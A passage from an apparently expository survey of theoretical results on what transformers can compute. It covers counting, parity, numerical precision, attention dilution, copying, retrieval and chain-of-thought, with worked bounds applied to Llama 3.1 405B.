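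3. Alice computes her tokens' part of the head's weighted average. This is a vector of *d* numbers, so she sends *dp* bits.
4. Bob adds his own part, runs the feed-forward network and reads off whether the highest count is 1 or 2.

They have exchanged *H*(*d* + 2)*p* bits, so this number must be at least *k*. The text has 2*k* + 1 tokens and the vocabulary needs 3*k* + 1, which gives

$$H(d+2)p\ \ge\ \min\left\{\frac{n-1}{2},\frac{m-1}{3}\right\},$$

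rounded down to a whole number. The constant that Ω leaves open is therefore no obstacle to applying the bound: it is roughly a half or a third. The size of the feed-forward network doesn't matter, because Bob runs it alone.

The argument does not extend to two-layer networks. Between layers, every position passes on its own vector, so the network is no longer limited to what fits in one weighted average per head. If *d* equals *m*, two layers can do the task, with the first counting every token and the second attending to the largest count.

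In this bound, width, heads and precision are interchangeable, so half as many heads with twice the width carry about the same number of bits. Other tasks don't allow such trades. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that one attention layer without a feed-forward network needs exactly *k* heads to compute the parity of *k* bits, regardless of its width or precision.

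One head and two bits are enough to show why. The head's output is a fraction with a positive denominator, so only the sign of the numerator matters. The numerator has the form $F(x_1,x_2)=f(x_1)+g(x_2)+\text{constant}$, because each token contributes separately. Parity requires *F* to be at least zero for 00 and 11 and negative for 01 and 10. But

$$F(0,0)+F(1,1)=F(0,1)+F(1,0),$$

so both requirements can't hold. With *k* heads, multiplying out the denominators leaves products that each involve at most *k* bits, and a similar cancellation rules out the parity of *k* + 1 bits.

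An attention layer with 128 heads could therefore compute the parity of at most 128 bits. Adding a large enough feed-forward network removes this limit for any fixed length, because one head can average the bits and the network can convert the average into the parity.

### Token vectors that lie close together

Yehudai and colleagues use a geometric argument that applies to networks of any depth. If many tokens are represented in few dimensions, at least two of them must have similar vectors, and the network can distinguish them only by magnifying the difference.

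Suppose every token vector has length at most *R*, and the closest two are a distance δ apart. Balls of radius δ/2 around the *m* vectors don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius *R* + δ/2. Volume in *d* dimensions grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so

$$m\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^d\le\left(R+\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^d,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \delta\le\frac{2R}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

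Now let *u* and *v* be the closest pair, and compare two texts. One consists of *N* + 1 copies of *u*. The other has *N* copies of *v* followed by a single *u*. The last token occurs *N* + 1 times in the first text and once in the second, so the correct answers differ by *N*. Let *K* be the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a distance between inputs. The network's two answers differ by at most *K*δ, so at least one of them has an error of at least

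$$\frac{N-K\delta}{2}\ \ge\ \frac N2-\frac{KR}{m^{1/d}-1}.$$

Yehudai and colleagues set *K* to $(HK_1K_2)^L$, where $K_1$ limits how much a head's value matrix can magnify its input and $K_2$ limits how much a feed-forward network can. This formula leaves out the residual connection, which adds each layer's result to the existing vector and can make *K* larger. The proof also omits positional encodings.

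In this formula, $m^{1/d}$ grows with the vocabulary size *m* when *d* stays fixed, although the paper's explanation mistakenly describes it as approaching 1. For *d* = 4, it is 2 for 16 tokens and 10 for 10,000 tokens. A larger vocabulary therefore pushes the vectors closer together, shrinks the term subtracted from *N*/2 and raises the guaranteed error. $m^{1/d}$ approaches 1 when *d* grows and *m* stays fixed, and the bound then becomes negative and no longer guarantees any error. The paper's conclusion that a larger vocabulary makes counting harder and more dimensions make it easier still agrees with the lemma.

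### The bounds for Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, a width of 16,384, 128 heads and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Meta trained it on texts of up to 131,072 tokens, using the 16-bit number format bfloat16.

A strict test of the one-layer bound also depends on the size of each head, which *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists as 128. Each head therefore outputs only 128 independent numbers, and Yehudai and colleagues note that this smaller number then replaces *d* in the proof.

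| Quantity | What the proof gives | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that one layer can carry, with full width | at least 42,666 needed | 33.6 million |
| Bits that one layer can carry, with 128 numbers per head | at least 42,666 needed | 266,240 |
| Distance between the closest two tokens | at most $2R/(m^{1/d}-1)$ | at most 2,785*R* |
| Error on the queried token at full length, any depth | at least $N/2-KR/(m^{1/d}-1)$ | no guaranteed error if *KR* is above about 47 |

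Even on the strict reading, a single textbook layer of this size exceeds the one-layer requirement by a factor of six. It would fall short only if it used fewer than three bits per number, and the real model has 126 layers.

The many-layer bound excludes even less. Two vectors of length at most *R* are never more than 2*R* apart, so a limit of 2,785*R* rules nothing out. For 128,000 tokens, the packing lemma improves on 2*R* only if *d* is below 17. *K* is also likely to be enormous. Even if no value matrix or feed-forward network magnified distances ($K_1=K_2=1$), the formula would allow *K* to be 128¹²⁶, or about 10²⁶⁵.

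Neither bound therefore shows that Llama 3.1 405B cannot count exactly at some length it accepts. Its width is smaller than its vocabulary, as in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but this rules out only the histogram method. (In small networks that Yehudai and colleagues trained, errors did grow as the vocabulary outgrew the width, but such experiments concern what training finds.)

### When 1/*c* and 1/(*c* + 1) round to the same number

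Rounding can merge two counts at much shorter lengths. A bfloat16 number has eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 1/256 and 1/128 are 1/32,768 apart. In units of 1/32,768, 1/190 is 172.46 and 1/191 is 171.56, so both round to 172. A network that stores 1/*c* in one bfloat16 coordinate therefore cannot distinguish 190 matching tokens from 191.

All smaller counts remain distinct from their neighbours. Near *c* = 500, about four consecutive values of 1/*c* round to the same bfloat16 number. Storing *c* itself helps only a little, because 256 and 257 also round to the same number.

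Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has 11 significant binary digits, and its first collision comes later, between 1/1464 and 1/1465. With *s* significant binary digits, no collision can occur for counts below about $2^{s-1/2}$. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have 24 such digits, so they can distinguish counts up to about 11.9 million.

A second coordinate can distinguish counts that round to the same value in the first. Suppose the value at the last position is 1 in one coordinate and 1.25 in another, so the head outputs both 1/*c* and 1.25/*c*. Then 1.25/190 is 215.58 in units of 1/32,768, and 1.25/191 is 214.45. These round to 216 and 214, so the second coordinate distinguishes 190 from 191.

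*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) gives a general upper bound on this effect. If all vectors have *d* coordinates and length at most *r*, and the network can't resolve distances below ε, it can distinguish at most $(1+2r/\varepsilon)^d$ vectors at one position. For *r* = 1 and ε = 1/256, the bound is 513 vectors with one coordinate and about 263,000 with two.

Using 1.25 this way works only if the rounding happens after the averaging. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) defines one kind of model that rounds the attention weights before averaging and another that does not. If the network rounds the weight 1/*c* first, both coordinates are multiples of the same rounded number, and the second adds no information. A second head with different scores could still help.

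Extra width can't replace precision indefinitely. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that the AC0 bound for constant precision holds even if the width grows polynomially and the network generates on the order of log *n* intermediate tokens. Such a network can't count exactly at every length, because it could then also compute parity, which lies outside AC0. Precision that grows with log *n* avoids this limit.

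Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, prove a related result for whole networks. They compare a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. If positional information fades with distance, the final vectors for the two texts become arbitrarily close as the text grows. At any fixed precision, the vectors eventually become identical, so the network has to give both texts the same count.

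The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens. In Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that at about 50 digits, the vectors for a row of ones and the same row with an extra 1 differed by an amount close to the limit of numerical precision. More varied digits delayed the effect, and in a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. Some models do better. In Dai and Fan's test, Claude Fable 5 counted up to 317 letters separated by commas, so it can't be relying on 1/*c* in a single bfloat16 coordinate.

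### Layer normalisation and the size of the weights

Researchers have disagreed about whether layer normalisation makes counting harder. It kept the output of Chiang and Cholak's parity network confident, even though rescaling every vector to a standard length might seem to erase a count that the length represents.

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) ask how long a network's trainable vectors must be for it to count the spaces in a text. The network is one attention head, without a feed-forward layer or positional encodings. The text has at most *n* spaces and letters, followed by a boundary symbol, and the output is a single number that must round to the correct count. The answer depends on where the normalisation happens and whether it has a learned scaling factor for each coordinate. The table gives the growth rates for fixed *d*.

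| Network | Vector length needed to count up to *n* |
|---|---|
| Raw scores as weights, no softmax or normalisation | does not grow with *n* |
| Softmax, then normalisation with learned scaling | $n^{3/4}$ |
| Softmax without normalisation | $n$ |
| Normalisation with learned scaling, then softmax | $n$ |
| Softmax, then fixed normalisation | $n^{3/2}$ |
| Fixed normalisation, then softmax | no length is enough once *n* exceeds the order of $e^{\sqrt d}$ |

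Without softmax, each space adds the same vector, so the outputs for successive counts are equally far apart and the count is easy to read. Softmax divides by the total weight, which also grows with each space. For a text of *c* spaces, the output is a fraction *c*/(*c* + γ) of the way along a straight segment, where γ is the weight of the boundary symbol relative to one space. If γ is 100, the first space moves the output by 0.0099 of the segment's length and the hundredth by only 0.0025.

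To output a single number that rounds correctly, the network needs nearly equal steps, so γ must be of order *n*². Each step is then about 1/*n*² of the segment, and the network must magnify it by about *n*² to change the output by 1. The embedding of a space and the final read-out vector each contribute a factor of about *n* to this magnification, so each needs a length of order *n*.

If normalisation follows softmax, the count becomes an angle on a circular arc. The start of the arc is nearly straight, so more counts fit there at almost equal spacing, and the network needs a magnification of only $n^{3/2}$. With fixed normalisation, the read-out vector must supply all of this magnification. Learned scaling factors can supply part of it, which reduces the magnification needed from the read-out vector to $n^{3/4}$, less than without normalisation.

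Fixed normalisation before attention gives all token vectors the same magnitude. This caps the attention scores, and therefore γ, so counting fails beyond a certain text length. Up to a constant factor, that length is $e^{\sqrt d}$, which is about 55 for *d* = 16 and about 4 × 10⁵⁵ for *d* = 16,384. Learned scaling or unrestricted query and key matrices remove the cap, so it does not apply to ordinary transformers.

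A language model also scores every token in its vocabulary, rather than outputting one number and rounding it. Shaffy and colleagues show that if each count has its own read-out vector, vector lengths need not grow with *n* under any of the softmax arrangements in the table. The read-out only has to distinguish each count from the others, so the steps need not be equal.

This shifts the difficulty to precision. In their constructions, the smallest margin by which the correct count wins shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*³ or 1/*n*⁴. In a small network they trained with 64-bit numbers, this margin fell from about 10⁻³ for texts of up to 100 characters to 10⁻⁶ for texts of up to 1,000. 16-bit formats could not represent such small differences between scores of ordinary size.

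### Yes-or-no questions about counts

Some questions about counts need only a yes or no, such as whether one word occurs more often than another. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can answer any such question that combines polynomial inequalities in the counts using "and", "or" and "not". The method uses only averaging and comparison.

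For example, take a text of nine tokens that contains three a's and two b's, followed by an end marker. The question is whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds 5.

1. The first layer averages over all ten positions and finds the shares of "a" (0.3), "b" (0.2) and the end marker (0.1).
2. The feed-forward network keeps the value 0.2 at every "a" and sets it to zero elsewhere.
3. The second layer averages these values. The result is 0.2 × 3/10 = 0.06, which is 3 × 2 divided by 10².
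4. In the same way, the network multiplies the end marker's share by itself to get 0.01. It then subtracts five times this number from 0.06. The result is 0.01, which is positive, so the answer is yes.

Each further multiplication requires another attention layer. The network needs no positional encodings, because the end marker occurs once and the length of the text can be computed from its share of the tokens. Without the marker, averaging would give the same result for a text and for two copies of it in a row. For polynomials of degree *k* with integer coefficients, the final result is an integer divided by $(n+1)^k$, where *n* is the length of the text without the end marker, so precision proportional to log *n* is enough.

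Sälzer and colleagues also trained small encoders to decide whether the number of b's is at most the *k*-th power of the number of a's, for *k* from 1 to 5. The encoders were about 99% accurate on texts of up to 500 letters and 94% to 97% accurate on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters.

This method cannot compute parity. Sälzer and colleagues prove that networks without positional encodings whose heads average over their highest-scoring positions can answer all questions built from polynomial inequalities and no others, which excludes parity. This is consistent with Chiang and Cholak's two-layer parity network, because that network uses positions to tell odd counts from even ones.

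Networks of this kind are still powerful enough that, even with two attention layers, no algorithm can always determine from a network's weights whether some text would make it answer yes. The proof requires texts of unlimited length, because with a maximum length one could in principle try every text.

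## Proofs about exact retrieval and copying

Retrieval means finding one item in a text and ignoring the rest, unlike counting, which combines information from the whole text. Looking up a phone number in a list is retrieval, and copying a string takes one retrieval per token. Two-layer transformers can represent both tasks with few resources. Most known limits apply to single layers, or to texts that keep growing while the weights stay fixed.

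### Induction heads

Suppose a text reads "Ana 52 Ben 17 Cem 88 Ben", with one token for each name and number, and the model has to continue it. An induction head finds the earlier "Ben" and outputs what followed it, 17. The mechanism takes two layers with one attention head each:

1. In the first layer, every position attends to the one before it and stores that token in spare coordinates. The position of "17" now also contains "Ben".
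2. In the second layer, the last position's query is "Ben", and the keys are the stored previous tokens. The match is at the position of "17", so the head copies "17" to the last position.

If "Ben" has occurred several times, a positional term in the scores can favour the latest occurrence. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that the mechanism works even without feed-forward networks. Trained networks also use it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a two-layer network reached 99.99% accuracy on a task of this kind. Accuracy fell only to 99.98% when the researchers cut the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output, so those heads only prepared information for the second layer.

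Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, compare the resources one and two layers need. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay constant, and precision only has to grow like log *n*. With one layer, the product of heads, width and precision, *H·d·p*, must grow in proportion to *n*. In a single layer, the last position's attention score for "17" depends only on the two tokens and their positions, not on the "Ben" next to "17".

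The proof uses a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has *k* bits, and Bob wants one of them but can't tell her which. She therefore has to send at least *k* bits. A one-layer network that solved the induction task would let her send fewer:

1. Alice and Bob write a text of *k* pairs. The second token of each pair is one of Alice's bits. The first is Bob's, and he writes "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others.
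2. The text ends with another "?", so the correct output is the bit that Bob wants.
3. As in the counting proof, Alice sends Bob her tokens' weighted average and total weight for each head, and he computes the output.

Alice's numbers must therefore carry *k* = (*n* − 1)/2 bits, or about 65,500 bits at Llama 3.1 405B's full context length of about 131,000 tokens. A single textbook layer of that model has 128 heads, each with 129 such numbers of 16 bits, for a total of about 264,000 bits. The theorem doesn't rule out the task for even one layer of this size, and the real model has 126 layers.

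### Matching pairs and triples

An induction head compares two tokens at a time. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) shows that tasks that require comparing three at a time are much harder for a single layer.

In their pair task, the tokens are whole numbers, and the network must report for each number *x* whether the text contains a *y* such that *x* + *y* is a multiple of *M*. One head of width 3 can do this by treating numbers as angles. If the query for *x* is the cosine and sine of 2π*x*/*M*, and the key for *y* is the cosine and minus the sine of 2π*y*/*M*, their product is

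$$\cos\frac{2\pi(x+y)}{M}.$$

This equals 1 exactly when *x* + *y* is a multiple of *M*. For *M* = 10, the number 3 scores 1 against 7 and at most 0.81 against anything else. Multiplying all scores by a large constant makes softmax put almost all of the attention on the matches. When there is no match, the attention goes to a blank token whose score before multiplication is, say, 0.9.

With this small width, the best and second-best scores differ by only 0.00002 for *M* = 1,000, so the constant has to be around a million in a long text. More coordinates would allow smaller scores.

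The triple task is to decide whether *x* and two other numbers add up to a multiple of *M*. Sanford and colleagues use the set disjointness method from the counting proofs to show that one layer can't do this on every input if *H·d·p* is at most *cn*/log log *n*, for an unspecified constant *c*. With 128 numbers per head, Llama 3.1 405B has an *H·d·p* of about 262,000, while *n*/log log *n* is about 53,000 at its full context length. The bound would apply to one layer of this size only if *c* were about 5 or more.

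For deeper networks, it is only a conjecture that some resource must grow as a power of *n*. Two layers can easily handle the inputs used in the one-layer proof. Extra structure also makes triples easier to find. If the other two numbers in a triple are always neighbours, one layer can add each neighbouring pair and a second can run the pair test. If all three numbers lie within *K* positions of each other, a single layer with width proportional to *K* log *n* is enough. Sanford and colleagues suspect that most triples in language, such as a subject, verb and object, have this kind of structure.

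### Attention dilution

Even if a head gives the right token the highest score, softmax also gives some weight to every other token. Suppose the target's score exceeds each of the other *n* − 1 scores by Δ. Dividing the softmax formula by the exponential of the lower score gives the target's weight:

$$w=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n-1}.$$

| Lead Δ | 1,000 other tokens | 1 million | 1 billion |
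|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95.7% | 2.2% | 0.002% |
| 15 | 99.97% | 76.6% | 0.3% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 32.7% |

Solving for the lead gives

$$\Delta=\ln(n-1)+\ln\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

For the weight to stay the same, Δ must therefore grow like log *n*, or by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. To get half the weight among a million other tokens, a token needs a lead of 13.8.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a transformer with fixed weights and a finite vocabulary cannot keep increasing the highest attention score's lead over the others as the text gets longer. Each layer is a continuous function of bounded vectors, so the scores stay between fixed limits at any length. If those limits are δ apart, no token in a text of *n* tokens can have an attention weight above *e*^δ/*n*, so every head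 eventually spreads its attention thinly.

How soon this happens depends on the head. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues found that the spread between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 in Google's Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. A lead of 5.8 would give the target only about 8% of the weight in that file. But the widest spread in Gemma 7B was 32.7, which would give the target half the weight against more than 10¹⁴ other tokens if they all had the lowest score. The theorem shows that scores must grow with length but does not rule out sharp retrieval from a million tokens.

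A small attention weight can also be enough to retrieve the target. With Δ = 10 and a million competitors, the target contributes about 0.022 times its value. If the other values are independent, have size 1 and average zero, they mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 0.001. Later layers could amplify the target. In this favourable case, Δ only has to exceed about half of ln *n*. In real texts, wrong answers often resemble each other and don't cancel.

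The formula also assumes that all competitors have the same score. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, allow any distribution of scores and study how much the network must scale them up to keep attention concentrated. The required factor grows at rates from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$, depending on how many competitors have scores close to the highest.

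To test whether dilution caused a failure, an evaluator can sharpen a trained network's attention by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) did this with six attention modules trained on tables of 8 cards to find a pair that completes a set. At 364 cards their accuracy was 72.0%, with three of the six at chance. At zero temperature, where the highest-scoring pair gets all the weight, the same modules reached 99.8%, so the rule they had learned worked on large tables and the earlier errors came mostly from dilution by softmax.

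Sharpening helps only if the right item has the highest score. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the relevant document among 256, then tested it on up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In one layer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual heads still ranked that document first more often than the model retrieved it, although their rankings also got worse.

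On one set of search queries, the model found the right document only 0.2% of the time at the full length. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents, and restricting some layers to a selection of the documents, raised this to 20.0%. A conventional search model built from the same base model reached 20.2%.

Dilution comes from softmax rather than from attention in general. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If *k* tokens score high enough, each keeps a weight of about 1/*k*, no matter how many other tokens the text contains.

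### Representational collapse

Dilution also makes some texts hard to tell apart. The theorem by Barbero and colleagues on a text and the same text with its last token repeated, which came up above as a limit on counting, follows from it in four steps:

1. In a decoder, the shared part of the two texts produces identical vectors, because no position can draw on later ones. Only the final positions need comparing.
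2. In the first layer, the extra token receives a weight that shrinks towards zero as the text grows. The other weights also become nearly the same in both texts, provided that positional information fades with distance. The two weighted averages therefore converge.
3. The network adds each average to the final token's own vector. Both texts end in the same token, so this vector is the same too. If the last tokens differed, this step could keep the texts apart.
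4. The feed-forward network is continuous, so it turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs. The same argument then applies to the next layer, and so on to the last.

With unlimited precision, the final vectors could still differ slightly, and a suitable read-out could magnify the difference. Rounding can remove it. Suppose a head attends equally to all positions and outputs, in one coordinate, the share of tokens that are "0". For a text of *n* tokens that are all "1" except for a final "0", the share is 1/*n*. Appending a second "0" makes it 2/(*n* + 1). If the final token's vector already has a 1 in that coordinate, the network must store 1 plus the share. The next bfloat16 number above 1 is 1 + 1/128, so any share up to 1/256 is rounded away, and both texts give exactly 1 once *n* reaches 511. The same happens from 4,095 tokens in float16 and from about 34 million in 32-bit numbers.

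Starting the coordinate at 0 instead of 1 could avoid this loss, because bfloat16 numbers lie much closer together near zero and can distinguish the two shares there. The theorem guarantees a collapse at some length for given weights and precision, but that length may be longer than any that people use.

Barbero and colleagues also show why the assumption about positions matters. They compare attention scores that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 with scores that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The two sets of softmax weights do not converge as the sequences get longer, so a suitable positional encoding might prevent the collapse.

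Their tests of Google's Gemini 1.5 show a milder kind of failure. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in 0, the model began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably, which it could not have done if the collapse had erased the digit under every prompt.

### Copying a string

An induction head that matches only one token can't copy most strings, because the same token may occur in many places. Matching several recent tokens solves this for most texts. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer transformer that finds where the last *g* tokens occurred in the original and outputs the token that came next. It works whenever no run of *g* tokens occurs twice. In a random string of *n* tokens from a vocabulary of *m*, the probability of a repeat is less than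 *n*²/*m*^*g*. With a vocabulary of 128,000, matching three tokens is enough to copy more than 99.9% of random strings of a million tokens.

This method fails on repetitive strings. In 010101, the digits 101 occur twice, followed once by 0 and once by the end of the string. A network could avoid the problem by tracking positions, but this is hard for a single layer because the distance from each copied token back to the original depends on the length of the string, and common positional encodings are best suited to fixed distances.

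Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, prove that no one-layer transformer with such an encoding can copy all binary strings of up to five digits. They also construct a two-layer transformer with rotary encoding, the standard type in current models, that copies every binary string up to a length that grows with the size of its weights. In their tests, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often miscopied long, repetitive strings. Since two layers are enough, they attribute these errors to how positional encodings affect training rather than to a limit on what the networks can represent.

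Copying at every length is a stronger requirement. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) notes that a transformer with absolute position encodings and fixed precision generally needs more width as the input gets longer.

### Accessible sequences

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, examines which outputs a model can produce across all possible prompts. It defines an output as accessible if some prompt makes the model generate it when software always picks the most probable token. The prompt can be any *k* vectors of length at most *r*, including vectors that don't correspond to text.

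If the network can't resolve distances below ε, it can distinguish at most $(1+2r/\varepsilon)^{dk}$ such prompts, and each produces one output. There are $m^\ell$ possible outputs of ℓ tokens, so some must be inaccessible when

$$\ell>\frac{d\,\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln m}\,k.$$

Beyond this length, the accessible share falls exponentially. Sampling does not help much, since an inaccessible output can never have a probability above 50%.

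To test the bound, the researchers froze several models and searched for one to five vectors that would make each model reproduce a given passage. Success stayed high up to a certain passage length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The bound overestimated the length per vector by a factor of 8 to 20, and more detailed estimates of how the models use their vector space reduced the overestimate to a factor of 5 to 11.

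The formula is much less informative about copying, where the prompt already contains the whole string. For a model with the width and vocabulary of Llama 3.1 405B and 65,536 distinguishable values per coordinate, it allows about 15,000 output tokens for each prompt vector, while copying needs only one.

A second theorem covers prompts of any length. It assumes that the network can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors have sufficiently similar distributions. The model then has only finitely many accessible outputs, so it can't copy every string. But the length at which the theorem guarantees a failure contains the factor $(1+4r/\varepsilon)^d$, where *d* is the model's width. If 2*r*/ε were only 1, that length would exceed 10²⁴⁰ tokens for a width of 512, and 10⁷⁸⁰⁰ for Llama 3.1 405B.

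The researchers also trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens, and accuracy dropped abruptly on longer strings. They present this drop as an illustration of the second theorem, but it occurred at lengths far too short for the theorem to explain.

### Models with a fixed-size memory

The counting argument for accessible outputs applies to any network with bounded vectors and finite precision, not just transformers. For models with a fixed-size memory, such as older recurrent networks and state-space models like Mamba, a similar argument gives a much stronger limit on copying.

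Jelassi and colleagues point out that a model whose memory has *S* possible states can produce at most *S* different strings after reading its input. With a vocabulary of *m* tokens, it can copy at most a share *S*/*m*ⁿ of all strings of *n* tokens. For example, a memory of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each can hold 2,050 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. At 2,051 tokens, the model can copy at most about one random string in 40,000. The limit therefore rules out copying at realistic sizes for almost all inputs, not just a few bad ones. Transformers avoid this limit because they keep vectors for every token, so their memory grows with the text.

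The order of text and question matters too. If a list of *k* bits comes first and the question asks for one of them, a fixed-size memory must hold all *k* bits, by the same INDEX argument that limits a one-layer transformer. If the question comes first, the model can store the question and pick out the answer when it appears. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on both versions with inputs of up to 30 tokens. On longer inputs, the fixed-memory models did poorly when the question came last, but made no errors and outperformed two of the transformer variants when it came first. Attention dilution does not affect fixed-memory models, because they have no softmax denominator that grows with the text.

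Jelassi and colleagues also tested how well trained models copy passages of ordinary text. The smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, did far better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The larger Mamba models had enough memory to store the passages, so the memory limit can't explain why they failed.

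## Proofs about intermediate tokens: what writing out the steps adds

Nearly every limit so far applies to a single forward pass. Each intermediate token adds another pass and feeds a result from the last layer back into the first. A network with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens before its answer can perform *L*(*T* + 1) sequential steps. With 43 layers, writing 1,000 intermediate tokens allows 43,043 steps, compared with 43 without them.

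A decoder can pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones only by writing a token. Later positions can use the vectors of earlier ones, but a vector in layer 20 can only influence the layers above it. A token passes back little information, since one choice from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits.

### The parity of eight bits

Suppose the input is 10110010 and the network writes one token for each bit. The token is E if the number of 1s so far is even and O if it is odd.

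| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Token written | O | O | E | O | O | O | E | E |

Each step needs only the last token written and the next input bit. One attention head can fetch the bit, which is always seven positions behind the last token. Let *r* be 1 if the last token is O and 0 otherwise, and let *x* be the input bit. The feed-forward network computes

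$$r+x-2\max(0,\,r+x-1),$$

which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. At step 7, both are 1, so the result is 0 and the network writes E. The final E is the answer, since the input contains four 1s.

One layer with hard attention is enough for this procedure. Without intermediate tokens, no fixed number of such layers can compute parity at every length. The same approach works for the five-cup task, with a different token for each of the 120 possible arrangements. The single-pass construction described earlier used 85 layers to compose a million permutations. Writing out the arrangement after each permutation takes a million tokens but no extra layers.

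Running results also give a network more to learn from during training, so they might help even if the network never used them as input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* tests this by giving some networks the running results as training labels at every position, but not as input. On permutations of five objects, the accuracy of these networks mostly stayed near 20%, which is chance. Only the networks that used their own running results as input solved the task well.

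### From a few tokens to an unlimited number

How much a network gains from intermediate tokens depends on how their number grows with the input length *n*. The table shows results collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta, plus one from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers*. The number of layers is constant in every result.

| Tokens written | Attention | Precision | Problems that the network can solve |
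|---|---|---|---|
| proportional to log *n* | softmax | constant | only problems in AC0 |
| proportional to log *n* | softmax | proportional to log *n* | only problems in TC0 |
| proportional to *n* | hard, with equal weight on tied positions | proportional to log *n* | all regular languages and all linear-time problems, but none that need much more than *n*² time |
| polynomial in *n* | hard, with equal weight on tied positions | proportional to log *n* | exactly the problems in P |
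| polynomial in *n* | softmax | constant, with width proportional to log *n* | all problems in P, with separate weights for each input length |
| unlimited | hard, with equal weight on tied positions | unlimited | everything a Turing machine can compute |
| unlimited | softmax | proportional to log *n* | everything a Turing machine can compute |

The first two rows rest on a counting argument. If a network writes log₂ *n* tokens and each is one of two symbols, only *n* different chains are possible. A circuit can check them all in parallel, find the one in which every token is what the network would have written next, and output that chain's answer. This adds only a constant to the depth.

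The argument barely applies to real models, because a vocabulary of 128,000 allows about 10⁵¹ chains of ten tokens. Even a few tokens can help a small network. Chen and colleagues study a chain of *L* lookups. On long inputs, a single layer can solve this task by writing *L* tokens, while *L* layers of similar size cannot solve it without written tokens. This doesn't contradict the first two rows, because they allow any constant number of layers, and *L* + 1 layers would be enough without written tokens.

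Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens, so a polynomial number of tokens is enough to solve any problem in P. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run a transformer for *t* tokens in about (*n* + *t*)² time, up to logarithmic factors, so a transformer that writes only polynomially many tokens can't solve problems outside P.

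The proof of the softmax result for P uses circuits instead. Each written token is the output of one gate. The positional encoding at each position gives the type of the next gate and the two earlier positions that supply its inputs. Attention fetches those two bits and the feed-forward network combines them, so a circuit with *T* gates takes about *T* tokens. Numbering *n* positions in binary takes about log₂ *n* coordinates, or 20 for a million positions, so the width has to grow with *n*.

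Intermediate tokens provably expand what transformers with constant precision can compute, because parity is in P but not in AC0. When precision is proportional to log *n*, the general gain in the table depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from P.

### Rebuilding a Turing machine's tape

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. At each step, its head reads a symbol on an unlimited tape, writes one in its place and moves one cell, following a finite table of rules. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate every Turing machine.

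A transformer has nowhere to store an unlimited tape. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, each written token instead records one step: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The network reconstructs the current cell from this log. Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and takes three steps:

1. It writes X in cell 0 and moves right.
2. It writes Y in cell 1 and moves right.
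3. It writes Z in cell 2 and moves left.

To find the symbol under the head, the network adds up the moves, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It then finds the latest earlier step at that cell, step 2, and retrieves the Y from that token. If the head has never visited the cell, the network uses the original input symbol or a blank. A feed-forward network applies the machine's rules to the symbol and the current state, and the model writes the next token.

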